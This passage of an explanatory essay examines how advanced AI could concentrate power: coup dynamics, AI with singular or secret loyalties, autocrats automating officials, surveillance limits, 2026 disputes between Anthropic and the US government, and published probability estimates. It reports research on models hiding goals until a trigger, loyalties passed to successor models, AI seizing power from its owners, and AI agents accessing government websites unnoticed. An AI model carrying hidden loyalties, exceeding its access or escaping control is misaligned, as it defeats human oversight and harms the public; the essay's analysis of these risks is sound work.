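If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, their short lag is less reassuring because it depends on American companies continuing to sell access to their best models. Distillation also helps developers catch up to a leader much more than it helps them overtake one. Theft could hurt the leader more. Parrack warns that China could erase most of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's parameters, and that American developers are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

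The United States also uses export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency to these controls. Davidson thinks the most likely way for one part of the world to outgrow the rest is for the United States and its allies to extend the controls. Because a Chinese company makes the best open-weight model, tighter controls could also leave everyone who relies on open models further behind.

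Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should stop making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, since authoritarian governments could use the best models for repression. The danger is real, though Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals. But the policies that keep advanced AI from a dictator also make it easier for a few American companies to become too powerful to challenge.

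### When would a lead become decisive?

Few of the conditions for domination hold now. The United States has most of the computing power but only about a quarter of the world economy. No company has a monopoly on frontier AI, and American companies compete fiercely and sell their models around the world, so they are far from the coordinated effort Davidson describes.

There is also little sign that growth is accelerating outside AI research. American output per hour is rising by about 2.4% a year. Even growth in the supply of chips has not sped up. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

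Secrecy is the condition that could change fastest, because a developer can stop selling its best model in a day, while building a robot industry takes much longer. Anthropic has already paused general release of new frontier models for safety reasons, and another company could do the same to preserve its lead.

The size of a lead depends on how far behind the follower is and how quickly the leader doubles its output. If the follower is L months behind and the leader's output doubles every D months, the leader produces about 2^(L/D) times as much as the follower.

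| Leader's output doubles every | Follower 3 months behind | Follower 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 512 times |

A nine-month lead is modest if output doubles every year but overwhelming if it doubles every month. The clearest warning that a leader could dominate would therefore be output doubling in much less time than the follower is behind.

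This argument only works if "output" means something that gives power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when energy, manufacturing, minerals and alliances also matter. A higher test score doesn't explain how, but a rapidly growing supply of drones, robots or successful cyberattacks might. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which makes test scores less useful.

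Every few months, an evaluator would also have to compare the leader's internal models with the best models available to everyone else. METR had enough access at Anthropic to begin doing this, but the company could still decide how much of the results anyone else saw.

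## Could a small group use AI to seize power by force or stealth?

A group could rule one country by taking over its government, without having to outgrow the world economy. People who have tried this have nearly always needed many helpers, but advanced AI might replace a lot of them.

### How coups succeed

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by people inside the state, usually soldiers. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Singh studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants for 300 hours. He thinks coups are coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do, rather than battles that the stronger side wins. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, and joining the losing side is dangerous, so most back whoever they think will win.

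Suppose an officer prefers the elected government. Standing by it is worth 2 to her whoever wins, and ending up on the losing side is worth −10. If she thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, standing by the government is worth 2 − 10p on average and joining the coup is worth −10(1 − p), so joining is better if p is above 0.6. If every officer has the same preferences, the coup will fail if they all expect it to fail, but it will succeed if they all think its chance of success is above 60%, even though none of them wants it.

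Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable, for example by announcing it on the radio before anyone can deny it. This can work with very few people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions a coup by 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and one by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. But about half of all coup attempts fail, according to Singh.

The same logic protects mature democracies. Soldiers there are mostly loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer ordered to surround parliament would assume that anyone who obeyed would soon be arrested. In countries with a history of coups, officers have less reason to assume this. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* cites Singh's finding that armed forces are much more likely to attempt a coup if they have already staged a successful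 one.

Plotters also have to keep their plan secret. If each conspirator has an independent 2% chance of giving it away, a plot among ten people has about an 82% chance of staying secret, but a plot among 150 has only about a 5% chance.

Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need civilians to cooperate. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. He points out that a government with sufficiently powerful AI could have replaced the people who refused to cooperate.

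### What AI would change

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking, which was far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. They cite a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI as efficient as the brain, each working day and night. Even a million copies would be several times the workforce of the Manhattan Project.

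Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make a coup more likely. One is singular loyalty, meaning an AI workforce obeys one leader above everyone else. They imagine an army that hurriedly buys robot soldiers because a rival power is arming. The manufacturer has trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled what they should do when the two conflict. The head of state now has robots that might carry out an illegal order, even if nobody was planning a coup. A clear rule would be hard to write, because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis a president and a court may disagree about what the law is.

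The second condition is secret loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. If AI systems did most of the work of developing their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and an army could end up unknowingly using systems that answer to a company executive. Researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until a particular moment, but those models were crude compared with what a coup would require. A loyalty useful in a coup would have to work in situations its designer had not foreseen.

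The third is exclusive access, where a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. Companies already use their models before releasing them. They are likely to restrict the most dangerous abilities even among their own staff, and fewer employees will need access once AI does the research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar danger, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually come to use it for personal ends.

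These conditions would reinforce each other. A chief executive with the best AI could hide a loyalty that outside inspectors with weaker AI could not find.

Most ways to use AI in a coup by force work only if an army has already deployed large numbers of fully autonomous weapons. The exception is a group that secretly builds its own weapons, which would need extraordinarily fast automated factories. Until such weapons are deployed or such factories exist, anyone planning a military coup in a mature democracy still has to persuade soldiers to join, and they are as unlikely to agree as ever.

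An army would not have to be fully automated to be vulnerable. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that it might be enough for 10% of an army's AI systems to be loyal to the plotters if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers, because doing nothing seems like the safe choice for a machine that has received conflicting orders. Human soldiers who stand aside when a coup begins can change their minds later, but a machine may not reverse that choice.

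Company executives would face more obstacles than heads of state. They would have to keep an AI model's loyalty to them secret for years, and someone might expose it by running a newly invented test on an old copy of the model. Davidson also doubts that one general-purpose model would directly control every drone and robot. An army would have hundreds of specialised systems, and its security staff would be looking for tampering by foreign spies. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its products to stage a coup. But manufacturers have had to rely on the army's soldiers to operate those products, and autonomous weapons would remove that need.

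Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about AI systems that act on their own, but his scepticism also seems reasonable when applied to a company executive, who has no authority over an army. It applies less to a president who already commands one.

### Replacing officials who could refuse

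An elected leader could do most of this openly. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could undermine civilian control of government, cites research showing that democracies now erode more often through leaders who expand their own powers than through classic coups. Such a leader fills the courts and the legislature with supporters, who then approve further changes. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020, and it is hard to say exactly when it changed.

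Officials can slow this process by refusing to take part. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than carry out the order. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the resignations caused a public outcry that helped to end Nixon's presidency. If an AI system had processed the dismissal, no official would have been needed to carry it out, so none would have resigned over it.

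Leaders can also use AI to identify officials who might refuse. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't see everything they do or think. Governments now collect more data about their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to be in separate systems. In the past, a minister who wanted to know which of 10,000 officials had delayed an order could ask only a few managers, who might have covered for them.

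AI would also make it easier for a leader to use existing laws against opponents. Most governments lack the staff to enforce every rule, so people break minor ones all the time. A president could use cheap AI to examine every line of every opposition politician's tax returns while ignoring those of supporters. Each prosecution might be legally sound, which would make the selective enforcement hard to challenge in court.

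The security forces are the most important officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that they can bring down a government just by letting others overthrow it, so rulers have to avoid antagonising them. Automated forces would remove that worry. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control over the army, but its framers did not foresee robot soldiers, so he isn't confident that the text would forbid an army of them that obeyed only the president. He also expects such a president would seldom need to use force, because opponents would know that the robots could clear any protest, and fewer would turn up.

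Gradually replacing officials with AI is a more plausible route to power than a sudden coup because each step can look like an ordinary efficiency measure. It is also slower and more visible, which gives courts, journalists and voters time to react. Automating the passport office is probably harmless, but a leader's plan to automate the electoral commission would be much more worrying, because the commission's job includes declaring when the leader has lost an election.

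### Why rulers would depend on engineers

Dictators have always had trouble with capable subordinates. A general who can win a war can also lead a coup, so dictators tend to promote people who are loyal but not very capable, and they get bad advice and badly run states as a result. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises Gunitsky's Foreign Affairs article with the security expert Bruce Schneier about whether AI could help dictators escape this trade-off. A dictator could use AI to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them.

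China has tried using software to monitor its own officials. Its Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Zero Trust is fairly old technology, so its record is weak evidence of what AI could detect today. But its withdrawal shows that officials can get rid of a system that works, as long as the state needs them.

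Replacing subordinates with AI is still mostly at the planning stage. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could take over the work of half the country's officials. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that autonomous AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years. If those operations are mostly tasks like issuing licences, the plan could succeed without making the rulers any safer, because the officials who do such work seldom lead coups. Russian state television is a clearer example of replacing people to secure loyalty. Shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a state television employee interrupted the news with an anti-war sign. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state broadcaster RT, has since said that some of its presenters are generated by AI, and pointed out that the police will never search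 their homes.

Gunitsky and Schneier argue that automation would leave a dictator dependent on a much smaller group, the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the AI. They call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who by the second century were selling the throne to the highest bidder. The engineers would decide which threats the system reported and how. If a rebel general marched on the capital, the engineers could delay the warnings by a few hours and wait to see who won, and the ruler might not notice until it was too late.

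Russia's treatment of its programmers suggests that governments take this dependence seriously. When many of them fled after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin offered those who stayed draft deferments and cheaper mortgages, and gave their employers tax exemptions. A surveillance system might need only a few engineers, but Gunitsky explains that a government can't know in advance which ones, so it has to keep a large pool of them content. But Russia also needs programmers for its banks and weapons, so fear of losing control of surveillance was probably not the only motive.

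Most autocracies can't build frontier AI and will have to rent it from abroad. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the Emirates' AI plans. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler whose police relied on those models would have lost them without warning and had no alternative. On the other hand, Gunitsky points out that rulers have long hired foreign guards because such guards have no local allies. In 2011, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor's firm half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts.

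Depending on engineers would make a dictator less secure, but it would do little to protect the public. Civil servants and soldiers who can refuse orders give the public some protection, because there are hundreds of thousands of them and they have relatives in every town. Fifty engineers could use the same power to demand money or choose the next ruler, and the country would still be an oligarchy because so few people would share power.

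### The limits of surveillance

AI's mistakes are another reason to doubt that it will make rulers secure. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone has to set the threshold for arrest. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who may become opponents, but if it is high, real opponents escape. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

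The problem is severe because serious plotters are rare. The table describes a hypothetical country of 100 million adults where 10,000 are plotting against the government.

| System | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: catches 90% of plotters, flags 1% of innocent people | 9,000 | 1,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| High threshold: catches 50%, flags 0.01% | 5,000 | 5,000 | About 10,000 |
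| Much better system: catches 99%, flags 0.001% | 9,900 | 100 | About 1,000 |

With the low threshold, more than 99% of the people flagged are innocent. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between tightening control and abruptly relaxing it. Their main example is China's zero-covid policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years, protests spread across the country in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December. The example fits the pattern, but the lockdowns applied to whole cities, so it is weak evidence about systems that predict which individuals are dangerous.

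Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that better engineering cannot remove the dilemma. No system will be perfect, but the bottom row of the table shows that a better one can greatly reduce both kinds of error. Their best response is that real systems will improve less than tests suggest, because people adapt by using coded language or private chats, and local officials manipulate the figures to please their superiors. Even so, AI could investigate each flagged person further before the police acted, which would clear many innocent people at little cost.

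False alarms also matter to a ruler only if the people wrongly suspected can resist. China's protesters could damage the economy by refusing to work, and clearing them from the streets would have taken a lot of police. A government that had automated both its economy and its police could set the threshold for suspicion as low as it liked.

Some governments already accept enormous numbers of false alarms. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* judges the overall record of digital repression to be mixed, but says that parts of it work as intended. In Xinjiang, in western China, the state combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghurs, a minority with little power to retaliate. That may be why the state has had so little reason to worry about errors.

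Surveillance can find a regime's opponents, but people still have to arrest them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that these enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. This is probably the most important current limit on authoritarian AI, and it will last only as long as enforcement needs people.

### If AI could maintain itself

Gunitsky assumes AI systems will need human engineers for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced they would soon be fully autonomous. His assumption looks less certain than it did a few years ago, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. AI can't yet handle the most important parts of model training on its own, but a dictator doesn't need to train the world's best model. Keeping an existing surveillance system running is much easier, so engineers could lose their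 leverage over a ruler before AI can fully automate AI research.

The ruler would still depend on suppliers. An American company can switch off a model it hosts, but the ruler could instead run a downloaded open-weight model, which nobody can switch off. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. Chips wear out and are harder to replace than models, because few companies can make advanced ones. Foreign governments could therefore put pressure on most automated dictatorships for years after the local engineers had lost their leverage. They would have much less influence over a dictatorship in the United States, which designs most of the chips, or eventually in China.

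A ruler would also have to decide whether to trust the AI. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggests that such doubts might deter a company executive. An executive who successfully gave an AI a secret loyalty would have shown that AI can hide its aims from nearly everyone, and ought to wonder whether it was hiding other aims from the executive too. Someone already rich and comfortable might not want to take even a 5% chance of handing the country to the AI.

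Davidson isn't convinced. He thinks the company might have much better tests than outsiders do, and training an AI to pass the outsiders' tests would not teach it to pass the company's. Companies also release models despite some risk of misalignment, so an executive who had already accepted that risk might not find a coup much more frightening. Davidson concedes that an executive planning a coup would want to spread the AI faster and further than usual, so worry about misalignment would be a reason to hesitate. But if the executive or a president wrongly trusted the AI, the coup could still succeed. The AI would later take power from the new ruler, but that would not help the people the ruler had overthrown.

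The need to trust the AI also makes it harder for a ruler to get rid of the engineers. A ruler who can't judge whether an AI is loyal has to rely on someone who can, and without any engineers the ruler could only ask other AI systems. Rulers have often divided their armed forces so that each part can stop the others, and a ruler could similarly buy AI from several suppliers. But this protects the ruler only if each system could stop the others, and then whoever controlled one of them would have some power over the ruler too.

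A cautious ruler might therefore keep more people in place than the technology required, but a president who expected to go to prison on leaving office would have less reason to be cautious.

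## Who would hold the power, and how likely is it judged to be?

A small group that ruled through AI would probably consist of company leaders, a head of government and their close associates, or some of each. American AI companies clashed with their government several times in 2026, and these disputes give some evidence about which side is stronger.

### Three candidates

The leader of a frontier developer can use the best AI before anyone else and decides how the company trains it. But company leaders have no army and no legal right to give the public orders, and their staff and data centres are within reach of a government that can raid, tax or regulate the company.

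The head of a democratic government has soldiers, police and legal authority, but usually has to buy AI from a company. Officials can also refuse orders, and voters can choose someone else. An autocrat has already overcome most of these domestic obstacles and mainly lacks the best AI.

In an alliance, a company could supply AI that carried out a president's orders without objecting, and the president could protect the company from regulators and rivals. Fortunato (2026), in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, thinks the United States already has a "mutual capture", in which the state depends on a few firms that answer to shareholders rather than citizens. China has no such tension between public and private power because it has abolished the separation between them.

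Voters might not notice an alliance of this kind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought imagines Americans continuing to elect whichever candidate offers the most generous benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what people believe. In her scenario, voters don't mind because they are getting rich.

The size of the group would depend on whose help its leaders still needed. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and company leaders have relied on boards and executives. If AI replaced these people, an alliance between a government and a company could shrink to two individuals.

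### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeal court's opinion, Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

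The government did much more than look for another supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), over the next few days President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military, so a company that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude for its accounts.

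According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the department had invoked two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. A judge in California blocked one designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August, calling the government's record of reasons "slim". In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

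Neither side got what it originally wanted. The department wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, but won only the right to keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic kept the restrictions and lost a customer, though it still completed the largest share sale on record two months later.

Anthropic's refusal matters because the two uses it would not allow are among those that would most help a leader seize power. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot". But one company's refusal is a weak protection when the government can buy from others, and Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* points out that the March ruling left the department free to do so. A supplier that agreed to "any lawful use" would be relying on the law to prevent abuse, and the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was lawful.

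Anthropic's position also faces a reasonable democratic objection. If the army depended on Claude, a private company's terms of use would become part of national defence policy without anyone having voted for them, and voters couldn't remove Amodei the way they can remove a government whose military policy they dislike. This is a good argument for having legislators set the limits, but a weaker one for letting the executive branch set them alone, since AI might help a president avoid accountability to voters.

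The department was already somewhat dependent on Claude. On 6 March, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, but allowed up to 180 days even though the department considered the software a significant risk.

### The June export order

The government had a much faster way to put pressure on Anthropic. On 12 June, a Commerce Department letter barred foreigners from the company's two best models, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic would need a licence to give access to any foreigner, including its own foreign employees. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) identifies the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched them off for Americans too, presumably because it couldn't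 check everyone's nationality overnight.

The government did not tell Anthropic exactly what it was worried about, but Anthropic thought officials believed someone could bypass a safeguard that prevented Fable 5 from finding security holes in software. The company complied, but LBC reported its objection that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. When the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

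The government prevailed here, forcing two of the world's most capable models off the market for more than two weeks without a trial or a new law. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control law and says it raises questions about whether the government can legally decide who uses an AI system. A court might eventually have ruled against the order, but a company that loses its best products can't easily wait months for a judgment.

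This power could stop a company leader who was becoming dangerous. It could also help a president force a company to cooperate, since Anthropic would fear another such letter far more than the loss of a $200 million contract. The order covered foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could presumably have kept using the models while the public could not.

### The White House commitment

On 29 September, Trump and executives from the largest AI companies signed a safety commitment over lunch at the White House. About 20 executives and investors attended, including Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the agreement critically. The agreement encourages companies to have internal controls during training, a team to prevent their AI from intruding into other people's systems, and an outside auditor who reports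 to an independent committee.

Zuckerberg said this committee would be each company's board of directors. At Meta, he has enough votes to choose the board himself, so the auditor would report to people he could replace. No public authority receives the reports, and the commitment is only "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned consequences for companies that broke it but did not say what they would be.

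The companies benefited from this even though, a few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites belonging to the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI had not noticed until outside researchers found out. Görgen concludes that self-regulation, which had been the companies' own choice, was now state policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027.

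The president also gave up very little. A proper law would have imposed rules on companies and probably limited what officials could demand of them. Without one, the companies avoid those rules and the president keeps the discretion that the administration used in June. This is the best evidence from 2026 that an alliance would suit both sides.

It is still fairly weak evidence, because governments often make voluntary agreements with industries and few of these lead to joint rule. The executives also disagreed about how much regulation they wanted. The day before the lunch, Amodei had given the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks.

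### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking agency, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on cryptography. The NSA wanted any further work left to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Both companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

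Nobody has clearly prevailed yet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had told the government about the weaknesses before announcing them, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards to their models, but they did not announce a pause.

Keeping the details secret is probably right, because publishing them could help criminals and hostile states before anyone replaces the vulnerable systems. But a few people at two companies and in the government now know about weaknesses in systems that everyone else depends on. Even justified secrecy can create the kind of small, well-informed group that an alliance would need, whether or not anyone in it wants power.

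### Who has the upper hand?

These disputes suggest that the American government is stronger than any one AI company. It could take away a company's customers or its products, while the company could only refuse to sell. Refusing still had some effect, since the Department of War never got the unrestricted version of Claude it asked for.

The balance could shift toward AI companies as governments use more AI. In June, an order to withdraw two models mostly hurt Anthropic and its customers. If the tax office, the police and the army all ran on those models, the same order would hurt the government more than the company. A company whose AI was far ahead of its rivals would be even stronger, because the government could not replace it. All four episodes took place in one country, and three of them at least partly concerned one company that was unusually willing to argue with the government.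 Other companies might have given in earlier, which would make an alliance easier to form.

### Estimates of the probability

Very few people have published probabilities for each candidate. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous essay in Forethought's newsletter, gives them. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

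Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. They are judged less likely mainly because a company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in, and the June order supports that reasoning.

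The United States has several times as much computing power as China, which may make the estimate for the autocratic route seem high. But the estimate covers the rest of the century, long enough for the lead to change hands more than once. An autocrat who won the race would also have less left to do to secure power, having already got rid of elections and independent courts.

The 23% figure is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and developers achieving operator alignment. Anyone who doubts either condition has to lower the figure. For example, if there is an 80% chance of superintelligence and a 50% chance that developers then achieve operator alignment, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9%. The table gives results for other invented chances.

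| Chance of superintelligence this century | 25% chance of solving alignment | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 80% | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% | 11% | 20% |

The risk rises from left to right, so in this calculation progress on alignment makes rule by a few people more likely. Alignment still matters, because the AI itself might take power if alignment fails. But a company could reduce one of these dangers while increasing the other.

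The figures in the table leave out any oligarchy that arises without superintelligence or with badly aligned AI, so the total risk would be somewhat higher. They also leave out much of what most people would call oligarchy, such as a dictator ruling only one country or a council of 200 people ruling the world.

All these numbers are judgements. Nobody can check how often 25 people take control of humanity's future, the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rains on about 23 of every 100 days given a 23% chance of rain. The essay's estimates combine gut feelings about the overall risk with a simple model whose inputs are gut feelings about smaller questions. Breaking a problem up like this can expose mistakes, but it can also magnify small differences of opinion. If a takeover needs four things to happen and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is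 about 6%. Raising each guess to 60% roughly doubles the result, to 13%.

Other estimates are very different. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, also on LessWrong, gives a probability above 50% that society's current course leads by default to stable autocracy. It includes a simulation in which the opportunity to prevent this ends around 2027. The author expects to be wrong in some specific ways and invites criticism of the model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because far more than 25 people could be in charge of a stable autocracy, but they would probably still differ if both used the same definition.

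The most useful part of nonplus's estimate is therefore the comparison between routes, not the total. Someone who thinks 23% is far too high could still agree that a president working with a company is more dangerous than a company acting alone. That comparison fits what happened in 2026 fairly well, although nonplus could see most of those events before writing.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed many more people using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts considered 24 risks from AI, but each rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels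 of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years.

Power centralisation came fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, almost level with the top three, which all scored 3.49. On average, the experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 18% if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and at 11% if they took sensible and affordable ones. When the researchers asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

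The 18% covers more than the chance of an oligarchy by 2030. The category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could mean authoritarian lock-in, a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A one-percentage-point fall in American workers' share of national income would cost them more than that each year. An expert who counted that as a financial loss could expect a catastrophe in this category without expecting anyone to seize power.

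The study reports a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. This range reflects how much the average might have differed with another sample of similar experts, and does not correct for a mistake that most of them shared. The researchers acknowledge that people who study AI risks for a living and volunteer for surveys about them may be more worried than other experts. They add that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. They also found more disagreement about risks like power centralisation, which have no historical record to base estimates on.

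One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations that develop AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. The researchers suggest that technical safeguards inside a model can do little to change the structure of a market. The experts largely agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to this risk, but they assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with it to developers and governments, which are also the most likely members of an oligarchy.

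The study's respondents answered before any of the 2026 disputes. The government's treatment of Anthropic might have made some of them less worried about companies and more worried about presidents, but the study did not ask about the two separately.

### Would the oligarchs keep control?

The writer Fernando Borretti argues that superintelligence would disempower its owners too. If he is right, people who hope to join the ruling group by buying shares in AI companies are mistaken.

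One reason to agree with him is that ownership is a legal claim, which is worth something only if other people or institutions respect it. A shareholder with 1% of an AI company relies on courts to protect that stake. If the company's leader and a president no longer had to obey the courts, they could cancel the shares and lose nothing. Most rich people would then be in much the same position as everyone else. They should perhaps worry more about AI-enabled oligarchy than they do, since they have a great deal to lose and few of them would hold power.

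It is less clear that the people who directly controlled the AI would lose power. If the AI had goals of its own, they might. If it had operator alignment, it would do what they intended, but they might still understand little of what it was doing. They would be like a ten-year-old who inherits a large company and has honest advisers. The child can reject any proposal but can't tell which ones to reject, and soon approves nearly everything.

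Rivals would make this worse. If two groups each controlled a superintelligence, the one that examined every decision would fall behind the one that didn't, so both would have a reason to hand over more decisions to the AI. A group with no rivals could go slowly, asking the AI to explain each choice in simple terms and leaving things as they were whenever the explanation was unconvincing. So Borretti's conclusion seems more likely to hold for several competing oligarchs than for a single group that has already won.

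The members of a winning group might also turn on one another. A president could have the company's leader arrested once the army's AI was working, and the leader, expecting this, might have trained the AI to prevent the arrest. In ancient Rome, two alliances of three men shared power, and both ended with one member ruling alone, first Julius Caesar and then Octavian. AI could make this kind of betrayal easier because the winner would no longer need the loser's soldiers or staff.

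None of this would return power to the public. If the owners lost control to the AI, other people would have no more say than before, and if one oligarch removed the rest, the oligarchy would become a dictatorship. Borretti's argument is still useful as a warning to anyone tempted to take power. A company leader who believed it, and so expected to lose everything within ten years of taking power, would have a strong selfish reason to support limits on everyone, including themselves.

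## What do people need to find meaning and to contribute?

Rulers who no longer needed the public might still pay everyone a comfortable income. Whether people could live well on it depends partly on what makes a life meaningful, and philosophers disagree about that. There is also some evidence on whether they could, mostly from people who lost their jobs or received money without working for it.

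### Caring about something worthwhile

The philosopher Susan Wolf distinguishes a meaningful life from a happy or a moral one. A parent who stays up all night to finish the wings on a child's butterfly costume acts out of love, not self-interest or duty, and people can love music or a garden in much the same way. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2007) argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to care about something that deserves it and actively engage with it.

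A man who loves smoking cannabis all day cares deeply about something of no value. A factory worker, by contrast, may know that the product is useful but take no pride in making it.

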